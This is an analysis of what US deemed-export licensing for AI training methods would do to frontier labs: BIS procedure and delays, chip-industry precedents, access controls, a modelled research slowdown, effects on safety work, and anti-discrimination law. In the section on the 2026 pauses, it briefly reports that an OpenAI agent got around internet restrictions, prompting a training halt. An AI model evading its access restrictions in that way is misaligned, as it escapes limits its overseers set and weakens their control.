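If BIS listed AI training methods for every country without exempting deemed exports, the San Francisco lab would need a license for its Chinese engineer to keep working with them. Each application covers a single foreign person, as Just Security notes. A lab with 1,000 technical staff, 30% of them foreign persons, would have to file about 300 applications.

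### From filing to decision

The lab identifies the technology by its ECCN and explains what the engineer will do with it and what will keep her from seeing more than the license covers. It also attaches her résumé, which officials read for signs that she might pass the technology on. A degree from a Chinese university on the government's blacklist would probably count against her.

A BIS licensing officer then makes a standard series of checks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). The officer checks that the application is complete, the names and addresses are genuine, the ECCN fits the technology, the stated use is plausible and the rules allow the recipient to have the technology. The officer also considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff and consults other agencies before sending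 the file to a senior colleague for approval. The inspectors looked at 76 approved applications for exports to China and found none that broke the rules.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can all review the application. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, BIS has nine days for its first review. It may then refer the application to the other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disputes between them go to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The clock stops in a few situations, including while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question, so an official with many questions can lawfully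 take much longer.

This procedure lets other departments resist a policy of refusals. The Pentagon wants the most advanced models for its own use, and its reviewers might argue for approving licenses for the people who build them.

Before refusing a license, BIS must tell the lab why it intends to, and the lab then has 20 days to respond. Once the refusal is final, the lab has 45 days to appeal, but only to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. The lab could still sue, but it would have few arguments because ECRA exempts licensing decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies.

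### What BIS's figures cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. That total doesn't separate out deemed exports. The newest public figures for deemed exports alone seem to cover 2018 to 2022, and BIS listed them on its website in April 2024. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often BIS refused licenses for Chinese engineers in 2025 or how long the engineers waited.

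In fiscal 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licenses for China, and 40% of them, about 310, were for deemed exports. For all countries and all kinds of export that year, it approved 8,735 applications, denied 206 and returned 1,826 "without action", meaning undecided, for example because they were incomplete. Outright denials were less than 2% of the total.

Approval rates differ considerably depending on whether they count returned applications, as CSET has pointed out. Shepardson reported for Reuters that, according to officials, 69.9% of all applications involving China were approved in fiscal 2022 and the other 30.1% were denied or returned. Those applications took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all countries. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, so a strict policy could produce very few recorded denials.

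In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 license applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Two years later, it was processing about a fifth fewer and taking much longer. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained to BIS about reports that it was holding routine applications indefinitely, and noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

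Exporters report far longer waits than BIS does. CSIS surveyed 31 of them between January and March 2026, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days and 33% more than 300. Some said delays were particularly long for deemed exports. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But BIS's average covers only applications it has finished processing, so one that has been pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS acts on it.

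A new AI control would add to this backlog. Five labs with 300 foreign persons each would file 1,500 applications, about 5% of what BIS processed in 2025. The agency had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and those positions cover enforcement and other work as well as licensing.

### How waiting can amount to refusal

Officials can approve the engineer's application outright or attach conditions. They might limit the license to one project or require the lab to keep her from accessing the model weights. They could even steer the research by letting her work on making models safer but not more capable, although they would need a national-security reason for that distinction, and the two kinds of work overlap heavily.

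Officials can also announce in advance how they will treat applications involving a whole country. BIS attaches a licensing policy to each control, ranging from case-by-case review to a "presumption of denial", under which an applicant must give officials a strong reason to approve. Its 2022 chip rules set a presumption of denial for China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023). A lab that faced such a policy would expect a denial and could reassign the engineer and her project immediately.

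BIS can delay an application without announcing it. The lab must keep the engineer from the controlled work while her application is pending, and under the EAR an application is not approved just because BIS hasn't answered it. If BIS doesn't answer for six months, she loses as much time on that work as if it had refused on the first day. In some ways the lab is worse off than after a refusal, because it doesn't know whether to replace her.

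A lab whose application is left undecided has nothing to appeal, since BIS has to give reasons only when it intends to refuse. The lab could ask a judge to order a decision, because the 90-day limit is law, but courts rarely grant such orders, and ECRA removes the usual ground for suing over an agency's delay. Officials who refused licenses in order to slow AI research would have to put some reason in writing. If they left the applications undecided instead, outsiders might be unable to tell a deliberate hold from a staff shortage.

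Several companies in the CSIS survey suspected that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leadership gave policy guidance. Companies that listed China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. But only 27 companies gave figures, and applications for China may take longer because they are harder to judge.

### What happened at the chip companies

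American chip companies have already faced delays in licensing Chinese engineers. Approvals used to take a few weeks, but by 2019 they could take six to eight months, according to Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Industry insiders told the newspaper that the slowdown, which began in 2018, had affected hundreds of jobs at companies including Intel, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries. Some companies lost candidates they considered critical. The delays also made it harder to move existing Chinese employees to certain projects, according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by Washington Post, Wall Street Journal on Continued Fallout*.

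Wu's *Casualties of trade war*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a Chinese man, Xiao Wang, who received a job offer in 2018 from the American unit of ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and lost the job before he started. TechNode's 2019 summary of the article, also titled *Casualties of trade war*, reports that other Chinese workers' licenses expired without renewal, even though officials generally approved more than half of deemed-export applications.

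BIS needed no new rule to cause this disruption, because the technology was already on the control list. It is far less clear how much the delays slowed chip development. The numbers come from unnamed insiders, and hundreds of jobs were few compared with the more than 100,000 at Intel alone. A frontier lab has far fewer employees, and a larger share of them would probably need licenses.

Companies have continued to complain. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed companies in July for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Delays in deemed-export licenses were a problem for 35% of respondents, apparently seven of 20. Some described rejections they considered unjustified and difficulty recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects.

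BIS has sometimes acted to avoid this kind of harm. In October 2023 it asked the public whether its chip rules should keep their exemption for deemed exports. Most comments supported the exemption, and some warned that a license requirement would force companies to remove experienced employees from their work. BIS kept it. In September 2024 it controlled the technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind, but let Chinese staff hired by 6 September keep their access if their company reported it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024). A control meant to slow a lab would lose most of its immediate effect if it included that provision, since the existing staff do the research.

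### Exceptions for partner countries

A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR for exports that would otherwise need a license. Companies can use some exceptions for deemed exports if the employee's country qualifies. One of the broadest, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers Japan, South Korea, most of Europe and, since 2018, India. According to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

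Exceptions could therefore turn a worldwide control into nearly a control on China alone. In the middle estimate, 30% of a lab's technical staff are foreign persons and about 13% are Chinese. If the lab could use exceptions for its Indian, European, Japanese and Korean researchers, it would have to apply for licenses only for its Chinese staff and a few others. Indian researchers would benefit most, because they wait so long for green cards.

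BIS decides which license exceptions apply to each entry on the control list, and it could allow none for AI technology. The temporary 0Y521 series already allows only one, for certain government uses. Removing the exceptions would slow labs the most, but officials would have to justify to allied governments why they were treating those countries' citizens as security risks.

### Splitting up the lab

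Once the lab knows who has a license, it must keep everyone else away from the controlled technology. Defense contractors, aircraft manufacturers and chip companies do this with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for deciding who may see what. Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. BIS can also make a plan a condition of the license.

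At a frontier lab, most of the difficulty would be in information security. The lab would have to identify the controlled files and sort its staff into groups with access only to the files their members could lawfully see.

Weights are the easiest to keep from unlicensed staff, because the lab could limit access to the stored files to a small group of citizens, green-card holders and licensed employees. If BIS controlled weights but not use of the model, this would probably satisfy the rule with little disruption.

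Training code is much harder to separate. Researchers constantly search, copy and change shared code, and a lab with a single codebase for its training system would need to split it. An engineer who couldn't see how the controlled part worked might not be able to tell why her own change had failed. The lab would also have to restrict design documents, experiment logs and chat channels that described the same methods.

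An unreleased in-house model that can search the company's code might explain to an unlicensed engineer a file that she cannot open herself. Just Security recommends that labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models return, because the usual logs of who opened which file would miss such an exchange. The model logs would also give the lab evidence if it had to report a violation. But they only record a release after it has happened, so the lab would still have to limit the model's access to match the user's.

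| Technology | What an unlicensed researcher could still do | What the lab could log |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Use the model without copying its weights | Attempts to open or copy the weights |
| Training code | Work on the parts that the control does not cover | Files opened, searched or changed |
| Unreleased models | Use a version that cannot reveal controlled methods | Prompts and answers |
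| Training methods | Use published methods and what she already knows | Documents and messages, but not speech |

### Penalties and the problem of conversation

A lab that ignored these limits would risk a civil fine of up to roughly $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An internal disclosure has no sale price, so the fixed maximum would probably apply, but a lab that let an unlicensed engineer open hundreds of controlled files might face a separate charge for each. The lab could also face criminal penalties, lose its export privileges and, according to the Inspector General's alert, be barred from practicing before BIS.

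BIS has recently become more aggressive about penalties, reporting about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million for 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. That case and the others that BIS highlights in its annual report concern products sent abroad, which leave shipping records and payments for investigators to follow.

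Releases inside an office are harder to detect. BIS relies partly on companies to track their foreign employees' access, and in 2024 the Inspector General found that BIS had no program to assess whether companies' procedures worked. BIS replied that companies limit access, vet their staff and use nondisclosure agreements. In 2002 the GAO had recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether companies obeyed the conditions in deemed-export licenses, and in 2011 it reported that the department still had no program to do so. A senior BIS official told the Inspector General's office in 2023 that BIS had since carried out the recommendation, but the office did not verify this.

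The controls are weakest against conversation. If a colleague explains a controlled method to the engineer over lunch, no log records it. Neither of them has much reason to report it, and their employer benefits from the exchange. The engineer also keeps everything she learned before the control took effect. The lab can let her use that knowledge without making a new release, so her understanding would become outdated gradually as her colleagues developed new methods.

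Fear of penalties might lead a careful lab to restrict unlicensed staff more than the rules require. Its lawyers could tell managers to keep them out of any meeting where controlled work might come up, even if most of the discussion was harmless. The rules could therefore slow a cautious company considerably while barely affecting a careless one.

### Vetting people instead of barring nationalities

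Just Security proposes deciding who gets access based mainly on a person's conduct and contacts. The proposal is modeled on section 126.18 of the arms rules (ITAR), under which nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled information. In some cases a company can instead check whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business or financial ties.

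The depth of the check would depend on the harm a person's access could cause. For most employees, the lab would check only their legal status and whether they appear on government blacklists. It would also review the foreign contacts of staff who use unreleased models or test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It would look much more closely at the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For the most sensitive jobs, the lab could borrow the government's criteria for security clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial problems, and repeat the checks over time.

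A system like this would catch some risks that the deemed-export rule misses, because it could also apply to citizens and green-card holders. It would let most foreign researchers keep working, so it would do little to slow a lab unless officials set the standard high enough that many people failed. Contacts can also be an unfair proxy for risk. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and calls them every week has regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that indicated a risk.

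Vetting does not replace a license where the EAR requires one. Just Security recommends that officials give more weight to an applicant's conduct and contacts, and it predicts that a good control plan would limit the number of people who need licenses. A plan could plausibly do that if the control covered only model weights or weapons-related information. If BIS controlled general training methods, most of the research staff would need access, and vetting could not keep the group small.

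Labs cannot easily investigate foreign ties themselves, partly because state laws limit background checks. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The help could include "assisting with personnel vetting," sharing intelligence about threats and improving data-center security.

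The memorandum does not require companies to accept the help or agencies to include vetting in it. It is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, whose department decides deemed-export applications. Passing a check would therefore not entitle a researcher to a license, though it might persuade the Pentagon and the Energy Department to support her application.

Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence from a lab and give it only a recommendation about a person's access. A lab would find a negative recommendation hard to ignore, and might remove the researcher from her project without learning what the concern was. Officials could restrict staff this way without refusing a license, and the researcher would have no license decision to appeal.

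## Estimating how much license denials would slow a lab

No frontier lab has worked for a year without its foreign staff, so any figure for the cost of refused licenses has to come from a calculation. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers in the United States. BIS has controlled its training methods, code and weights for every country, with no exceptions, and refuses every application. The estimate needs five inputs, and all of them are assumptions:

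- Foreign persons make up 30% of the researchers. This is the middle estimate from green-card waiting times, not any lab's own count.
- Of those, 80% need controlled technology for their work. This is a guess for a control on methods and code. Under a control on weights alone, the share would be much lower.
- The lab recovers a quarter of the lost work by reassigning people. This is also a guess.
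- The lab's computing power (compute) stays the same.
- The pace of research varies with the square root of research labor, so a lab with a quarter of the staff would work at half the speed.

On these assumptions, 240 of the 300 foreign researchers lose access to their work. Reassignment recovers the equivalent of 60, so the lab's effective staff falls 18%, to 820. The square root of 0.82 is about 0.906, so research runs about 9% slower and 12 months of work takes about 13.3 months. In general, the time in months is 12 ÷ [1 − f × n × (1 − r)]^e, where f is the foreign share of researchers, n is the share of foreign researchers who need access, r is the share of work recovered and e is the exponent, here one half.

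If BIS refused licenses only to nationals of countries that supply 10% of the staff, 12 months of work would take about 12.4 months. It would take about 14.3 months at a lab where half the researchers were foreign persons. The estimates also depend on the guess about how much lost work a lab could recover through reassignment. In the 30% case, a lab that recovered none of it would need 13.8 months, and one that recovered half would need 12.8.

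### How much a smaller staff matters

Because of the square root, the slowdown is only about half as large as the loss of staff. One reason to expect something like this is that the lab keeps all its chips, so the remaining 820 researchers have about 22% more compute each. Managers would also presumably cancel the least promising projects first.

Research is also hard to divide among many people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Some steps in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones to finish, and researchers must spend time coordinating. Trammell was writing about adding millions of AI researchers, but the same reasoning implies that a lab that loses some of its researchers loses a smaller share of its output.

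The exponent can be estimated from what labs spend. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent of one third. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill put compute at 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, with a central figure of 67%, which also leaves about a third for labor. But they describe these shares as guesses, and a company that is short of chips or good researchers may not be spending efficiently.

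Other published exponents are higher, though they measure different things. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a figure of about 0.4 for human labor on Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, but for researchers across the whole economy, and it does not account for compute separately.

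| Foreign persons refused licenses, as a share of staff | Effective staff | Months needed, exponent 1/3 | Months needed, exponent 1/2 | Months needed, exponent 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| 30% | 820 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 700 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 15.7 |

The spending figures are the closest match to a frontier lab, so the square root probably overstates the slowdown a little. With an exponent between one third and 0.4, 12 months of progress would take 12.8 to 13 months in the 30% case. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to get better evidence: survey lab managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute. Officials considering license denials could instead ask how much slower progress would be with 18% fewer researchers.

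The estimate covers research, but a lab also improves its models by training them on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, while the compute used for training grew four to five times a year. If these trends continued but algorithmic progress slowed by 9%, the lab's overall progress would slow by about 4%, and 12 months of progress would take about 12.5 months. Under a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, it would take about 12.7 months. Both figures are probably too low, since the lab needs engineers to run larger training runs, and some of them would be foreign persons.

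### Whether compute can replace researchers

A lab short of people might buy more chips and run more experiments. How well that works depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If it is zero, each is useless without a fixed amount of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute replaces researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. From the size of that shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that compute replaces researchers easily. The estimate fell to −0.10 in a second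 version, which counts experiments near the size of the lab's largest models because researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data are thin. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts include staff who do no research, and they had to piece together much of the pay data from job postings and salary websites. They also assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. That assumption fits poorly with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute, their estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. Both also worked on the Cunningham paper, which calls their earlier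 findings inconclusive.

The choice between the two versions matters less for license denials than for Whitfill and Wu's question, which was whether AI systems could speed up research enormously without more chips. The loss of staff from denials is too small for substitution between researchers and compute to make much difference. With the 18% loss of staff, and assuming that compute is two thirds of research spending, research effort falls by 6.2% if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, by 6.4% if it is 1 and by 6.8% if it is 0.5.

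The result changes only when the elasticity is very close to zero. If every experiment needed a fixed number of people, and the lab had just enough people for its chips, then losing 18% of them would idle 18% of the compute. Research would slow by 18%, and 12 months of work would take 14.6 months. That seems unlikely, because a researcher can usually run a few more experiments, though less carefully. If the lab already had more people than its chips could keep busy, the slowdown would be smaller.

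Expert opinion is just as uncertain. AI researchers interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even if AI supplied abundant labor. They also thought that better-designed experiments could get much more out of the same chips, and guessed that abundant AI labor might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary lab with normal compute but a fifth of the employees, each working 50 times slower. If you expect that lab to achieve much less than a normal one, you must think labor matters a great deal, but the example is too extreme to show how much an 18% cut would slow a lab.

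### AI agents as replacement staff

A lab could also give the lost work to AI agents. An AI agent is not a foreign person, so it needs no license to read controlled code, and a green-card holder can direct it.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several 2026 figures on how much research these systems do. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents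 had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a lot of code for an experiment nobody needed. OpenAI has not published the level of its share, which may have started close to zero. The companies are also reporting on their own products. In their own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often failed at complex debugging, which is where a lab would most miss someone who had worked on its training system for years.

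Even a large gain from AI might not protect a lab from license denials. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, a lab that loses 18% of its people still loses 18% of its research labor. AI reduces that percentage only if agents can work without a person directing each of them. In Whitfill and Wu's equation for a fully capable AI researcher, AI labor adds to human labor. If a lab with 1,000 researchers had agents that did as much as another 1,000, it would lose 180 out of 2,000, and 12 months of work would take 12.6 months instead of 13.3. If the agents did as much as 3,000 researchers, it would take 12.3 months.

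Agents are probably somewhere between a tool and a colleague. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, all of them necessary, and some of which only people can do, though that share shrinks as AI improves. License denials would then slow a lab mainly if the barred researchers were doing those remaining tasks. Agents also run on chips, so a lab that replaced people with them would have less compute for experiments unless it bought more.

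If BIS also controlled a lab's unreleased models, barred researchers would lose their best tools and get less done on the work still open to them. A slower lab would also finish its next model later and wait longer for better agents, which would slow its research further. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. A one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and they put the recent figure at about 9% at most. A delay would therefore grow somewhat from one model to the next, but not without limit.

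### Losing the most important people

The estimate wrongly treats all 1,000 researchers as equally valuable. A few people choose a lab's research directions, and losing one of them could slow the lab more than losing 20 recent graduates.

The best historical evidence comes from a much worse event, the Nazi government's dismissal of many scientists. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the effects of those dismissals on German science with the effects of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies, and the reduction lasted into the long run. Losing 10% of facilities reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last. Dismissing star scientists reduced output far more than dismissing others.

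Waldinger's results suggest that an exponent based on spending could understate the importance of people. But the comparison with buildings may not carry over to a lab whose largest research expense is chips. An LSE summary of the study similarly notes that science has come to rely much more on expensive equipment. The scientists in the study were also dismissed outright, whereas an engineer without a license can stay at the lab and help with anything the control does not cover.

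Stars also make their colleagues more productive. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the collaborators of 112 leading academic scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. If everyone remaining at the lab suffered a loss of that size, 12 months of work would take 13.6 to 13.8 months. That is close to a worst case, because the 5% to 8% drop was among co-authors, and most of the lab's researchers would not have worked closely with the barred stars.

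Many of the most influential researchers, however, would probably have green cards already. Most of those barred would be early in their careers, so their average influence would probably be below that of the staff as a whole. A young company could still lose a key researcher, because someone two years out of a doctorate sometimes leads one of its most important projects.

### An order against one lab

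If only one lab needed licenses, its barred researchers could move to competitors.

Researchers often move between rival labs. Meta staffed its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 largely with researchers from rivals. California law voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor, and a worker on an H-1B visa can generally start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own petition. Changing jobs can force her to repeat parts of a green-card application, though she usually keeps her place in the queue once the government has approved the first employer's green-card petition. A researcher close to getting a green card might therefore prefer to wait before moving.

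Suppose there are five labs of 1,000 researchers each, and BIS restricts one. If all 240 barred researchers leave, that lab loses the work it would have recovered through reassignment and slows by about 13%. If the other four labs hire 60 each, each speeds up by about 3%. The average pace across the five labs falls by only 0.2%. This estimate leaves out the months new hires need to learn a different system, but also any general know-how they bring, which helps the rivals.

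If BIS restricts the leading lab, progress at the frontier slows until a rival catches up. If it restricts any other lab, the leader gets extra staff and the frontier moves slightly faster. An order against one lab would therefore do almost nothing to slow the whole field.

If BIS restricted every American lab at once, this route would close. Some researchers would move to university work or to products the control doesn't cover, and others would go abroad.

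### Why the slowdown would change over time

Research would probably slow more than estimated in the first months, because the lab would have to take some of its remaining researchers off their own work to hand over projects and split its codebase. If 50 people spent three months on this, research during those months would be about 12% slower instead of 9%.

After that, the lab would start to recover. It could sponsor green cards, hire more people who need no license and give more work to AI agents. If these steps reduced the loss by a third each year, research would run 9% slower in the first year, 6% in the second and 4% in the third. The lab would lose about 2.4 months of research over three years, compared with 3.4 months if it never adapted.

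Falling behind also makes further progress a little easier. In the basic model that Cunningham and colleagues use, improvements can become harder to find as algorithms get better. If so, a lab that has made less progress has easier discoveries left. It can also read what its competitors publish.

The persistent losses that Waldinger found are the main evidence against expecting a full recovery. A lab would have more money for replacements than a German university had in the 1930s, but a lasting control would also affect recruiting, because many new doctoral graduates are international students who would need licenses too. The effect of losing current staff would fade, while the loss of recruits would continue. For a lab that normally doubled its staff every year or two, the lost recruits could soon matter more than the lost staff.

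### Safety and security work

License denials could slow work on making models safe more than work on making them capable, especially if BIS controlled only weights.

Much safety research needs direct access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its answers by examining the calculations inside it. Other safety researchers retrain copies to find out whether the model has learned harmful behavior that ordinary testing misses. Security engineers who protect the weights from theft may need access to the systems that store them. Researchers who work on training methods need the weights less often.

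License denials could slow safety research more than other research. Suppose that 100 of the lab's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and that 80% of them need the weights, compared with 20% of the other researchers. As before, foreign persons make up 30% of each group, and the lab recovers a quarter of the lost work. Safety research would then be about 9% slower and other research about 2% slower. These shares are guesses, but it seems right that safety research would slow more as long as safety staff depend more on the weights than other researchers do.

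Reassigning staff could widen the gap. A lab that lost engineers from its next training run could replace them with citizens and green-card holders from its safety teams, and commercial pressure would encourage it to. Rozenshtein warned that a control could keep out the people who fix a model's flaws, and reassignment would take American staff off that work too.

Officials could reduce this harm by licensing safety and security work more readily. The lab could also move barred researchers onto safety studies of models whose weights are public, which might enlarge a few safety teams. But these models are usually less capable than the lab's newest ones, so some dangerous abilities would not show up in them.

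### Comparison with the 2026 pauses

A lab that worked 9% slower for a year would end the year about five weeks behind. With the exponent of one third, it would be a little over three weeks behind. A denial covering 10% of staff would put the lab about 11 days behind.

These delays are about as long as the pauses labs imposed on themselves in 2026. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks in August while it prepared its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned such run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). For several weeks, Anthropic paused the reinforcement-learning tasks it considered riskier, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

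The August pauses probably set each lab back by less than their length, because they covered only certain kinds of training. Researchers could keep analyzing results, writing code and preparing the next run. So a year of refusals in the 30% case would probably set a lab back further than either pause did. OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions, the company stopped most training and testing of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If a pause that broad halted nearly all research for more than five weeks, it would set the lab back further than a year of refusals would.

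The companies also aimed the pauses at particular training runs that worried them. OpenAI could hold back its largest run while it improved its safeguards. If the government had denied licenses instead, citizens and green-card holders could have started that run on schedule and operated it.

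## Staying within employment discrimination law

A lab that hired only American citizens to avoid export penalties would usually break federal law. Excluding green-card holders, refugees and asylees also wouldn't help it avoid those penalties, because they don't need deemed-export licenses either.

### Who has which protection

The main statute, 8 U.S.C. 1324b (*Unfair immigration-related employment practices*), is part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It forbids employers with more than three employees to refuse to hire people, or to fire them, because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most green-card holders. The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes these groups and all other green-card holders, so anyone a lab may not turn away for their citizenship status can read its controlled files without a license.

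The people protected by section 1324b are not quite the same as those who need no license. Green-card holders usually become eligible for citizenship after five years of residence. Those who don't apply within six months of becoming eligible lose the protection of section 1324b but still need no license.

The Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa needs a license and isn't protected against citizenship-status discrimination under section 1324b, so a lab could decline to hire her because she is on a visa without violating that section. At a company the size of a frontier lab, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does protect her against discrimination based on national origin, meaning where she or her family comes from.

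Section 1324b exempts citizenship-status discrimination "otherwise required in order to comply with law, regulation, or executive order". Many employers have assumed that export rules qualify. The Justice Department, which enforces the statute, disagrees, and it issued guidance in April 2023. The revised version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), explains that the EAR and the arms rules (ITAR) contain no hiring requirements, but do require an employer to get permission before giving certain workers access to controlled items. A company can comply by hiring the worker and restricting their access to those items.

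The exception would matter more if officials barred all noncitizens from working on a model. The lab would then have to exclude green-card holders too, and it could cite the exception if it turned them down for jobs that consisted of that work. The June 2026 order did not let Anthropic do this, because Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which does not cover green-card holders.

The statute also lets an employer choose a citizen over a noncitizen if the two are equally qualified. This does not justify a citizens-only policy, which rejects noncitizens before anyone has compared qualifications.

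### Companies that misread the export rules

The business-jet maker Honda Aircraft published at least 25 job postings in 2015 and 2016 open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and green-card holders. The Justice Department concluded that the company had misunderstood the EAR and ITAR. In a February 2019 settlement, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay a civil penalty of $44,626 and remove the restrictions. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) describes a similar settlement in 2021, in which the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $37,008 over 12 mechanic jobs that it had allegedly reserved for citizens.

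General Motors required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would hire them. It also combined its export screening with its check of new employees' permission to work, so it demanded specific documents from noncitizens who had the right to choose which ones to show. The company paid $365,000 in April 2023, according to the Justice Department. A lab that rushed to determine its staff's legal status could easily make the same mistake.

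The government's largest test of the law ended without a ruling. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had claimed publicly that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs ranged from cook and dishwasher to rocket engineer. The government sought back pay for rejected applicants, civil penalties and changes to the company's policies.

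SpaceX denied wrongdoing and sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the Justice Department's in-house judges held office unconstitutionally. The court halted the department's case against SpaceX in November 2023, before SpaceX had filed an answer to the complaint. The Trump administration dropped the case for good in February 2025, according to the *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the office where those judges sit. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) notes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was then playing a leading role in the administration's Department of Government Efficiency.

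The government kept its reading of the law after the dismissal. In November 2025 the same administration settled with Jonal Laboratories, which had limited hiring to citizens and green-card holders partly because it misread ITAR. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the company required no payment, since Jonal had never applied the policy to an applicant, but it required Jonal to make clear in its policies that export rules don't govern whom a company recruits, promotes or keeps, even when a worker needs authorization to see controlled information.

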